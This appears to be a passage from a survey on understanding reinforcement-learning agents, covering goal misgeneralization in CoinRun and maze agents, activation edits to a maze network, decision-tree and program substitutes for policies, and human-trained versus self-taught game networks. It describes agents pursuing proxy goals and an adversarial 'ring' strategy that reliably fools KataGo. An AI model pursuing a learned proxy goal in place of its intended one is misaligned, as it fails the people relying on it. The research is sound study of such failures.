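Varying the goal's position even slightly during training can help a lot. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the CoinRun agent ignored the coin far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. The maze agent needed more variation, and kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese was spread over quite a large region around it. All these agents had trained on 100,000 different layouts, which taught them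 to get around unfamiliar levels but not what to look for there.

The network's policy and value outputs can even learn different goals. Langosco and colleagues averaged the value output over 950 CoinRun images and found that it was high at the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible. When they made the end wall permeable, the value was highest just before the wall. A researcher predicting behavior from the value output would have expected the agent to stop there, but it ran straight through in all 114 cases. The policy had learned to move right, while the value output had learned to associate the wall with reward. Training could not have revealed the difference because the episode ended at the coin.

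An agent that competently goes to the wrong place differs from one that is merely lost, and Langosco and colleagues define the difference formally. They compare two explanations of a path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The probability $p_{\text{agt}}$ averages over policies that each pursue some reward $R$, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ averages over fixed rules $d$ that have no goal. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward or rule is before any behaviour is observed. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment while $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. On scripted paths in a 20 × 20 grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a path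 that wandered at random unless it met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. It also uses only behaviour, so it can't show whether anything inside the network corresponds to the goal.

### A maze network with two goals

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for such a thing in one of these maze networks. The network has 3.5 million weights in 15 convolutional layers and receives the maze as a small colour image. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares of a 25 × 25 grid.

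The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path to the cheese and only one to the corner. The square where these paths split is the decision square. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes with a decision square and with the cheese outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese, the intended goal, in 71.4% of them. With the same weights, the network goes to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others.

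To see whether the layout predicts the choice, the researchers fitted a logistic regression,

$$P(\text{cheese}) = \sigma(b - w_1 d_1 - w_2 d_2 - w_3 d_3)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Here $d_1$ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, $d_2$ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and $d_3$ is the straight-line distance between those two. On mazes held out from the fitting, the regression was right 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so the three distances eliminate a bit more than a third of the errors.

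Most of that accuracy comes from $d_1$, which reaches 77.3% alone. Mini and colleagues draw attention to $d_3$, the straight-line distance, because it doesn't affect how far the agent must walk. They conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of getting it. The evidence for this is thin. Dropping $d_3$ lowers the accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Across 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, its effect had the expected sign in nine, was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one. The effects of the other two distances had the expected sign in all 13.

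### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers, laid out like the maze. The researchers found by inspection that 11 of these channels are active at the cheese's location. To test whether the channels matter only because they track the cheese, they replaced the channels' values with those from a different maze. If so, the swap should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, it changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was elsewhere. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's position, but also some other information.

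Then the researchers edited the channels by hand. They set one activation out of 32,768, in channel 55, to +5.5 at a chosen position, and the agent often went to that part of the maze. To measure the effect they used the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps along the direct path to the target:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

In 13 × 13 mazes, the probability of a correct step toward the target averaged 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 for an edit to all 11 channels. The success rate over a whole path is a different measure. At 0.695 per step, an agent completes a ten-step path without a wrong move only 2.6% of the time, though it may still arrive after a detour. The edits worked less well for targets far from the route to the top-right corner. Real cheese at the target attracted the agent more strongly than any edit, so the network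 must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

They also built two vectors to add to or subtract from the activations. The cheese vector is the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the same maze. Subtracting it in 100 mazes made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. The top-right vector comes from comparing a maze with a version where a path leads to the extreme top-right corner. Adding it drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect.

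### Belief or motive

The 11 channels that Mini and colleagues describe as representing a goal may only encode where the cheese is, which is closer to a belief than to a motive. A false belief about the cheese's location would send the agent to the wrong square just as an altered goal would. Their results support this reading. In most of the mazes they show, subtracting the cheese vector has the same effect as removing the cheese, and the vector works in another maze only if the cheese there is within about two squares of its position in the original maze. If the vector encoded how strongly the agent desires cheese, one would also expect adding it to increase cheese-seeking, unless cheese-seeking was already at its maximum.

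The top-right vector is better evidence for a motive, because the corner contains no object for the agent to be mistaken about. Mini and colleagues hypothesise that the network tracks a priority for going to the corner, which the vector raises. But the vector comes from a maze with an open path to that corner, so it might instead encode the presence of the path. The distinction between motive and belief hardly matters for predicting this agent in mazes with one piece of cheese. It would matter for an agent that had learned to avoid cheese, which would also need to track the cheese's location. Finding the same channels in that agent would not show whether it would walk towards the cheese or away from it.

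An agent with several possible targets offers a better test, because its choice of target can change while all the objects stay in view. Researchers later trained a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, on the Procgen game Heist, in which the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks on the way to a gem. When the researchers removed the locks and put each object in its own arm of a cross-shaped maze, the agent could have gone straight to the gem. Instead, it kept its habit from training and went to the blue key first 93% of the time.

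In this network, all the objects shared the same channels, which responded to each object at a different level. Sparse autoencoders trained on the layers showed the same pattern. Strongly negative activations marked the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit, and they rose towards zero as it collected each object. Setting a region's activations to zero made the agent avoid that region, whichever object was in it, and doing this in 13 of a layer's 32 channels was enough for it to work every time.

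The researchers could also change the agent's target by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. The agent went to the green key in 94% of trials at +4.8 and to the red key in 52% at −5.8. A uniform shift can't mark a false location, so it appears to act on the choice of target. But activations also rise as the game progresses, so the positive shift may make the network respond as if the blue key were already gone, which would again be closer to a false belief, this time about the stage of the game. Large shifts also push activations outside their normal range. Most of these results come from a single checkpoint of one network.

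### How a weak player beats a superhuman Go program

The maze and CoinRun agents are small. Much more skilled policies might fail less, which can be tested in Go. Players take turns placing stones on a board, and they capture a connected group by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by self-play with an AlphaZero-style tree search, although its developer also gave it some hand-made inputs, such as counts of liberties.

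In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. The researchers blocked that strategy with a simple rule and trained again, and the new adversary found a more serious weakness.

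The adversary starts by playing badly, so KataGo soon has a huge lead. It leaves a small group of stones that looks lost, and gets KataGo to surround that group with a ring of connected stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring with moves that a person who has played for a few months might find. But KataGo usually predicts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it.

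| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 simulated lines | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo resist the attack, but the attack works at any practical level of search. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 simulated lines, and simulating 10 million takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The adversary itself plays at the level of a novice and loses to human amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

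People can learn the attack too. The team's Go expert studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, and also beat Leela Zero, another self-taught Go program. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won just 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero. The expert had presumably learned the general idea of the ring, while much of the adversary's play was specific to one opponent.

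### What goes wrong inside KataGo

Wang and colleagues compared pairs of boards that differ by a stone or two, where one board has a complete ring and the other a broken one. The true state of the game is almost the same on both boards, but many versions of KataGo evaluate them very differently. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. The same channels changed when KataGo's developer trained it on ring positions, and they showed no unusual difference when the ring was broken on both boards.

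This finding locates a symptom of the error, which may arise before layer 26, since differences between the older and the retrained networks became pronounced from about layer 21. The comparison also shows only a correlation, and Wang and colleagues suggest intervening on these channels in future work.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, hypothesizes that the network may count a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, that information would come back to where it started, and the network would count the same liberties again. A ring with three liberties would seem to have six after two laps, and the network would judge it very safe. This would explain KataGo's misplaced confidence, but nobody in these studies has traced the counting through the weights.

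### Defences and new attacks

Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08%, have started from positions containing rings of stones. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a KataGo with a moderate search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games when KataGo simulated 4,096 lines of play per move, still by capturing rings.

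Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The first alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which distant points on the board can exchange information directly. Wu had suggested that convolutional layers learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups, so a transformer might not have had this weakness.

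| Defence | Simulated lines per move | Games lost to a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences lost to new forms of the ring attack. The new attacks vary the size of the ring and the stones inside it, which would hardly matter to a human defender. Training did protect against attacks the defender had already met, so the defenders seem to have learned to handle particular rings rather than ring attacks in general. The defences also made attacking harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 simulated lines, but only 4% at 4,096. A different attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 lines against the version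 from December 2023.

With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an agent that only plays copies of itself may never be punished for its blind spots. But Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, found the weakness in a convolutional network trained without self-play, perhaps because rings are rare in human games as well. They trained two Go networks on a million games between strong human players. On 24 of the adversary's games, what they call the attack probability was 70.44% for the purely convolutional network and 23.91% for one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. The mixed network did much better, but it was tested on a fixed set of games, and Tseng and colleagues found fixed attacks easy to defend against.

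Both Go teams proposed training against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests two such methods in a two-player game. Both produced policies that were harder to exploit than an agent trained alone, but a newly trained opponent still learned to win more than half of its games against each of them.

### Predicting a failure before seeing it

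Behavioural statistics predicted the maze agent's choices fairly well, but Mini and colleagues chose that network because it was known to misgeneralize, and they fitted the regression to thousands of examples of this failure. The method predicts when a known failure will recur. For KataGo, statistics from ordinary games would have been misleading, since any rating system would predict an almost certain win over an opponent that plays like a novice.

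Internal analysis could do better, because a mechanism may apply in situations that nobody has sampled. In these studies, however, it came after the behavior had been observed. Wang and colleagues compared complete and broken rings because the adversary had already exposed a weakness involving rings that they hadn't known about. In the maze network, the 11 channels roughly predict the effect of an edit, but Mini and colleagues don't report whether the channels predict the choice between cheese and corner any better than the three distances do. An incomplete account can also mislead, as it does in Leela's forgotten puzzles, and saliency maps didn't help people predict what a Pac-Man agent would do.

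Researchers anticipated some of the goal failures by thinking about the training levels. Matthew Barnett proposed the keys-and-chests game in 2019 and Evan Hubinger proposed the maze with fixed cheese in 2020, and Langosco and colleagues built on both ideas. Anyone who knows that the cheese never moved during training can see that the agent might learn to seek its location instead of the cheese. But they can't predict from this which goal the agent will learn, and someone first has to notice what never varied. In Go, nobody had thought to vary rings of stones until an adversary trained only to win produced them.

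Of the agents discussed so far, the Sokoban network comes closest to a case where researchers predicted a failure from an agent's internals. They correctly predicted that the network could prefer a longer route if that route had a head start, but they created the head start by setting the network's activations themselves. They had therefore predicted a flaw in the mechanism, but not yet a level that the agent would get wrong.

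## Replacing the network with a readable policy

Researchers who can't predict a network's behavior from its internals can try to replace the network with a readable policy. They first train the network by reinforcement learning without constraints, then fit a decision tree or a short program that imitates it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 88 works on interpretable policies, more than on any other way of explaining an agent. Of these, 34 fit a readable substitute to an existing policy, and 54 make the policy itself understandable.

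A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, each of which usually compares one input with a threshold. In Pong, a tree might test whether the ball is in the upper half of the screen, then whether it is moving down, and then choose "stay". The tests and the final actions are the tree's nodes. A person can follow the path to any single action, and software can check every path.

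### How VIPER builds a tree

The simplest approach is to record the network's play and fit a tree to it. But the tree will make small mistakes, and these lead to states the network never visited, for which the tree has no examples. In Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, the remedy is to let the tree play while the network supplies the right answers. Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

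1. The network plays a batch of games, and VIPER records each state with the network's action.
2. VIPER draws a training set from the recorded states, favouring those where a mistake would be costly.
3. A standard algorithm fits a tree to this training set.
4. The tree plays the next batch of games. VIPER looks up what the network would have done in each state the tree reached, and adds these pairs to the record.
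5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and VIPER keeps the tree that performs best in validation.

The probability of drawing a state in step 2 is proportional to

$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the state's value under the network's policy, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return to expect if the agent takes action $a$ first and the network plays on from there. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible mistake. Suppose the ball in Pong is moving away, and the three actions have values of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.88. The weight is 0.02. If the ball is about to reach the paddle, and the values are 0.9 for staying and −0.6 for moving either way, the weight is 1.5, so VIPER draws this state 75 times as often.

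### Tree sizes and proofs

For Atari Pong, VIPER ran 80 rounds of 10 games each. The network took the screen as input, but the tree took numbers that people chose: the ball's position and velocity, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) of the agent's own paddle. None of these numbers described the opponent's paddle.

A VIPER tree with 769 nodes matched the network's perfect score of 21. DAgger, the earlier method that VIPER extends by weighting the states, needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. VIPER needed 127 nodes to score 20, so most of the larger tree serves to win the last point. VIPER's trees are not the smallest possible for their performance, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

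A tree of 769 nodes has 384 questions and 385 endpoints. If the tree were balanced, each move would take about nine questions, which a person can follow. But *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that deep VIPER trees are not interpretable in a stronger sense, because a person could not work out the policy's actions unaided.

Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that software could verify. For five random states in Atari Pong, they measured the tree's robustness, meaning how far all the inputs could change without changing its action. This took under three seconds per state. A verification tool for neural networks, applied to a separately trained network, took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the states and hit a one-hour limit on the fifth. A robust tree chooses the same action despite small measurement errors,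 but that action may still be bad.

Proving that the tree never loses requires equations for how the game evolves. The researchers didn't have these for Atari Pong, so they used a toy version in which a wall replaces the opponent. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in test games. The researchers then used a constraint solver to check whether the ball, starting in the upper half of the screen, could fail to come back up. The solver found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it, which hadn't happened in the test games. After the researchers added one question at the top of the tree, the solver proved that the tree never loses as long as the ball's vertical speed stays above a minimum. Each proof took about five seconds.

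### When 95% agreement is not enough

Researchers often judge a substitute by its fidelity, the share of states in which it agrees with the network. If a tree agrees on 95% of states and disagreements are independent, a 100-step episode contains five disagreements on average, and the chance that it contains none is $0.95^{100}$, about 0.6%. For a 99% chance of an episode without disagreement, the tree would have to agree on about 99.99% of states.

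Real disagreements are seldom independent. They may cluster in situations where the tree has no suitable question. If the tree disagrees half the time in one episode out of ten and never in the others, its fidelity is still 95%, yet 90% of episodes contain no disagreement. But if the 95% was measured only on states from the network's own games, the first disagreement may lead the tree into states where it agrees much less often.

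The cost depends on where the tree disagrees. Bastani and colleagues show that, without discounting, the expected difference in return between the network and its substitute $\hat\pi$ is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, \hat\pi(s_t))\big)\Big]$$

over the states $s_t$ that the substitute visits. With the Pong values above, five disagreements while the ball is moving away cost at most 0.1 in total, whereas a single one at the paddle costs 1.5.

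One of their theorems shows how misleading fidelity can be. In a simplified version, the network walks left along a corridor to a door and goes through it to a large prize. A substitute that always walks left agrees with the network everywhere except at the door but gets no reward, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but reaches a prize nearly as large at the other end. VIPER's weighting helps because a mistake at the door loses a lot of reward. The weighting also improves the guaranteed bound on lost return for learners with a convex training problem. Fitting a tree isn't a convex problem, so for trees the weighting is only a heuristic.

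Someone who only wants the tree to play Pong well can mostly ignore its compounding disagreements with the network. These disagreements matter much more when the tree is used to predict the network's whole route, or in games like Sokoban, where one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

### Programs that fill in a human sketch

A short program can also replace the network. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to a car-racing simulator. People first write a sketch, an outline of the program with gaps, that lets the program switch between PID controllers. These are standard formulas that correct an error according to its current size, its recent total and its rate of change. A search then fills in the numbers and switching conditions, looking for a program that acts like a trained network. As in VIPER, the network also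 labels situations that the program reaches by itself.

One of the programs controls the accelerator using only two of the car's 29 sensors. It sets the target engine speed to 0.44 when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and to 0.40 otherwise. The programs were slower than the network, with lap times of 62 seconds against 54 on one track and 159 against 110 on the other. Without the sketch, the search hit its 12-hour limit before finding a program that could finish a race. The reward in this task is also dense, since it depends on the car's speed, angle and position at every step.

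The programs finished four unfamiliar tracks on which the networks crashed, which seemed to show that programs generalise better. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove slowly, so they halved the reward for speed and trained new networks. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the first training track, and 4 of 15 the second. Of those that did, between 69% and 100% also completed each unfamiliar track. The networks that completed the second training track were also faster on it than the program.

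Rajabpour and colleagues found something similar in grid puzzles. They gave networks the same kind of limited observations as the programs, plus the network's own previous action. These networks got full scores on much larger grids in four of five tasks, while the programs did so in two. At least part of the programs' apparent advantage therefore came from what people let them observe. Rajabpour and colleagues suggest testing programs on tasks that need structures networks struggle to learn, such as a stack, which returns the most recently added item first.

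### A flaw in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, force an agent to base its decisions on named objects and relations. An object detector lists what is on the screen, and fixed functions calculate relations such as distances and speeds. A small network learns to act on these numbers, and VIPER turns it into a decision tree. In the experiments, the objects came from the console's memory, almost without error. The agents matched or beat ordinary deep agents on most of nine Atari games, though people had removed concepts they thought irrelevant and, in some games, added intermediate rewards.

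In Pong, the tree of an agent without this help compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then noticed that the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are 99.6% correlated, so following the paddle works nearly as well as following the ball. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, the agent's score fell to the level of random play.

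Ordinary deep agents failed just as badly in this test, although their saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles. Examining the tree had led to this test, which also exposed a weakness in networks from which no tree had been extracted. The researchers fixed their own agent by removing the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. It could then play both versions.

The trees depended heavily on the relations that people supplied. Removing these relations lowered the trees' scores in six of the nine games but lowered the networks' scores in only one, because a network can recompute a relation from positions. A tree that tests one number at a time can't directly check whether the ball is higher than the paddle. It needs a series of tests on the two heights, but one test is enough if the difference in height is already an input.

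### Training the tree itself

Imitation is unnecessary if reinforcement learning can train the tree directly. This is difficult because a small change to a threshold usually leaves every action unchanged, so the gradient is zero. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) gives each test in the tree a strict yes-or-no answer when the tree acts, but calculates gradients as if the answer varied smoothly between 0 and 1. A neural network still estimates values during training, but the tree alone chooses the actions.

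Their trees average about 50 nodes after pruning. The table compares them with trees distilled from a network, which average 292 nodes. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Tree trained directly | Distilled tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swing up a jointed arm) | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| Pendulum (hold a pendulum upright) | −323 | −854 | −191 |
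| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | −57 | −150 | 241 |

Directly trained trees do much better than distilled ones on Pendulum, but on LunarLander both kinds perform far worse than the network. The distilled trees were made with a simpler method than VIPER. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that the two methods perform similarly when the trees are small, so using VIPER would probably not have changed the comparison much.

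Marton and colleagues also used a tree to find a case of goal misgeneralization before testing for it. In a small grid world, the agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal that is always in the top-right corner during training. The tree had rules for keeping an empty square on the agent's left, which amounts to following the wall, and for not stepping into lava, but none for finding the goal. The researchers inferred that it would fail in other layouts, and it got stuck when they moved the goal and the lava. A new tree trained with random positions included rules for recognising the goal and solved the changed levels. The environment's designers built it to test for such failures, so the researchers knew roughly where to look. But the tree also showed them which habit the agent had learned, which they could not have determined from the training levels alone.

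### How far readable policies go

In the largest of these comparisons, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, including ordinary trees, trees whose tests combine several inputs, linear formulas and very small networks. To compare the policies fairly, they rewrote each one as a plain list of Python operations. They then measured how long the program took to choose an action, as a stand-in for the effort of following one decision, and how large it was, as a stand-in for the effort of reading all of it.

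The two measures can rank policies differently. A deep tree is quick to follow for one decision but long to read in full, so a small network can be more readable than a tree by the second measure. The best compromise between readability and score was a tree in Pong and a small network in LunarLander. The number of inputs had the largest effect on how long a good policy took to choose an action. Readable policies could solve Pong, where 20 numbers describe the objects, but none of the policies solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180. The study had no human participants, so it shows how compact these policies are but not how well people understand them.

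### A substitute is not an explanation

The main objection to policy extraction is that people supply the structure that makes the policy readable. They chose the ball's velocity as an input for VIPER, the controllers for the racing program and the relations for the Atari trees. A tree can test only the inputs it is given, so it has to approximate or leave out any concept that has no name, like those found in AlphaZero.

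VIPER's Pong tree shows how a good substitute can give the wrong explanation. The original network learned from the screen, so it may have followed the opponent's paddle, as later Pong agents did. The tree had no input for that paddle, so it would have had to represent the same behaviour as following the ball. In ordinary games, the two rules would nearly always give the same move. If the opponent became invisible, a network that followed the opponent's paddle would fail, while the tree would play as before. High fidelity in ordinary play therefore doesn't show that the tree uses the same information as the network.

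Proofs about the tree don't transfer to the network either. The original toy Pong network did not have the flaw that the solver found in its tree, and Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether the network had others. Marton and colleagues raise the same problem for distilled trees in general, since one can't be sure that a tree still represents the policy when performance drops after distillation. A tree trained directly avoids this problem because it is the policy, but it doesn't explain any network.

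The best reply is to use the substitute in place of the network. Someone who runs the repaired toy Pong tree doesn't need to know how the network chose its moves, because the proof applies to the tree itself. This is a good reason to prefer a readable policy wherever one performs well enough. Replacing the network is much less useful for LunarLander or Seaquest, where the substitute plays much worse.

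Even when the tree plays perfectly, someone has to state the property to prove and supply an accurate model of the environment. The proof also assumes that the tree's inputs are correct, so if another network has to find the ball on the screen, the proof doesn't cover that network's mistakes.

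## Learners with and without human knowledge compared

People have to supply the structure that makes a decision tree readable. Training a network on human examples might similarly make the network easier to explain, if it picks up human concepts along the way. Testing this means keeping three quantities apart:

- *Similarity to human behaviour* is how often a network chooses what a person chose.
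- *Presence of human concepts* is how much better a probe recovers them from the network's activations than from a suitable control.
- *Success of an explanation* is how well an account of the network predicts its behaviour in new situations or after an intervention.

Similarity is the easiest to measure, because it requires only recorded human decisions.

### Go networks with and without human games

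In 2017 DeepMind compared AlphaGo Zero, which learned by self-play, with a network of the same design trained to predict moves in online games between strong players. Both trained for three days, and DeepMind tested them on a separate set of professional games.

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Mean squared error in predicting who won | 0.207 | 0.177 |

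The self-taught network was worse than the human-trained network at predicting professionals' moves but better at predicting who would win their games. With a tree search added to each network, the self-taught player overtook the human-trained one within 24 hours of training. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Among networks that learn from human games, those that predict human moves better can also be stronger players. In DeepMind's work on the first AlphaGo, small gains in predicting expert moves led to large gains in strength. This relation no longer held when the training moves came from a source other than human games.

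A network that plays less like people may still contain human concepts. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) looked for them in two Go networks in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*. One network had learned by imitating 228,000 games and played at the level of a good amateur. The other was ELF OpenGo, a self-taught program similar to AlphaGo Zero. They collected about 10,000 games in which volunteers had commented on individual moves for learners, then fitted linear probes to predict from a network's activations for a position which of 30 Go terms its comment contained.

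The imitation network averaged 68% and the self-taught one 70% on the measure used for the capture-the-flag probes, where guessing scores 50%. For "eye", an empty point that one player's stones surround, the scores were 67% and 73%. The two networks' scores correlated at 0.97 across words.

That correlation is weaker evidence of shared concepts than it looks, because some words are easier to predict than others from any network. "Fuseki" means the opening, and a probe can probably predict it by detecting that the board is nearly empty. Such differences in difficulty would make the scores agree even if the networks worked quite differently. The averages are more informative, and they don't suggest that the self-taught network has fewer human concepts. But that network is also much stronger, has a different architecture and receives past positions as input. The past positions may explain its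 higher score on "ko", a repeating capture (86% against 80%). Tomlin and colleagues report a comparison with random weights only for the imitation network.

### Maia, Leela and Stockfish

Maia is a chess network that reuses Leela's design but learns from human games. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained nine versions, one for each 100-point rating range from 1100 to 1900, each on 12 million games between players in that range. They tested every program on about 500,000 positions per range, excluding early opening moves and moves made in time trouble. The table shows where some of the programs matched human moves best.

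| Program | Best match with human moves | Rating of those players |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, search depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, search depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, early in training | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, later version | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on 1500-rated players | 52.2% | 1700 |
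| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9% | 1900 |

Every version of Stockfish matched the moves of stronger players more often than those of weaker ones, with scores between 33% and 41% across all ratings. Weakening Stockfish by limiting its search therefore didn't make it play like a weaker person. The accuracy of Leela's versions barely changed with the players' rating, and the version in the middle of the table matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100 or 1900. Only Maia's versions were clearly most accurate near the rating of the players they had learned from. Maia's lowest score was 46%, when the 1900 version predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, and even this equalled the best score of any Leela or Stockfish version in the main tests.

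Leela's moves became more like people's during training, even though it never saw a human game, presumably because people often find the good moves too. Its strongest version chose the same move as the 1900 version of Maia in 63% of positions, but matched the deepest Stockfish in only 47%. Leela can agree with Maia more often than with people because Maia always plays the move it rates most likely, while individual players vary. Stockfish still relied on hand-written evaluation rules, so human knowledge in that form didn't produce more human-like moves than self-play did. Some of that difference may come from Stockfish's kind of search, since adding even a small tree search to Maia lowered its accuracy in predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points.

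### What a network needs to imitate people

Imitating people may also require a network to represent things that don't help it play well. The current board, with a few details such as castling rights, is enough to determine the best move. But when Monroe and colleagues also gave a small version of Maia-3 the previous seven positions, its accuracy at predicting human moves rose from 54.0% to 55.4%, with most of the gain at low ratings. Maia-3 also takes both players' ratings as input. Such a network has to track players' habits and likely mistakes as well as chess, which could make it harder to explain than one trained only to win.

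Monroe and colleagues found readable features in Maia-3. They trained a transcoder with 8,192 features on two middle layers, and many features responded to forks, pins and other familiar patterns at particular squares. They call these results preliminary. Lin and colleagues used a similar tool and found readable features in a self-taught Leela network, so such features don't require training on human games.

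Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used Maia-3's rating input to change its skill without changing any weights. He deleted each of the 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. If $m_\ell$ is the total size of these changes for the heads in layer $\ell$, the average depth of the computation is

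$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

Suppose heads in layer 2 contribute 0.6 at every rating, while heads in layer 5 contribute 0.1 at a low rating and 0.6 at a high one. The average depth, weighted by contribution, rises from 2.4 to 3.5, although the layer 2 heads contribute just as much as before.

The real network behaved much like this. Litman studied forks that attack the king and queen at once. When he raised the rating from 700 to 2500, the average depth for knight forks increased by 0.88 of a layer in the eight-layer network. For forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it increased by 0.52 to 0.55. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount throughout, while the contributions of two later heads grew to four to eight times their earlier size. An explanation of knight forks at a rating of 700 would therefore leave out much of what matters at 2500.

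Quiet moves and blunders also shifted to deeper layers, though less than knight forks did. Some of this general shift may not affect play, because a deletion that changes every move's score by the same amount leaves the choice of move unchanged. Still, the result suggests that if a human-trained network and a self-taught one differ in playing strength, differences inside them may come from skill rather than from the presence or absence of human data.

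### A video game without familiar cues

Human knowledge also affects how people expect an agent to behave. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much players depend on this knowledge. They built a platform game in which the player fetches a key and reaches a door while avoiding spikes and enemies, and is rewarded only at the end. They then redrew the game to hide familiar cues but kept its rules and layout. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

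The researchers also trained new agents by reinforcement learning on each of several versions of a smaller game, because the full game was too hard for the agents. In the smaller game, a robot has to reach a princess while avoiding enemies and fire. A standard method failed even on this game, so the researchers used an algorithm that adds a reward for curiosity.

| What the new graphics hid | Average time for people | Agent's learning time |
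|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes | baseline |
| What each object is | 4.3 minutes | no significant change |
| Which surfaces support or can be climbed | 4.7 minutes | no significant change |
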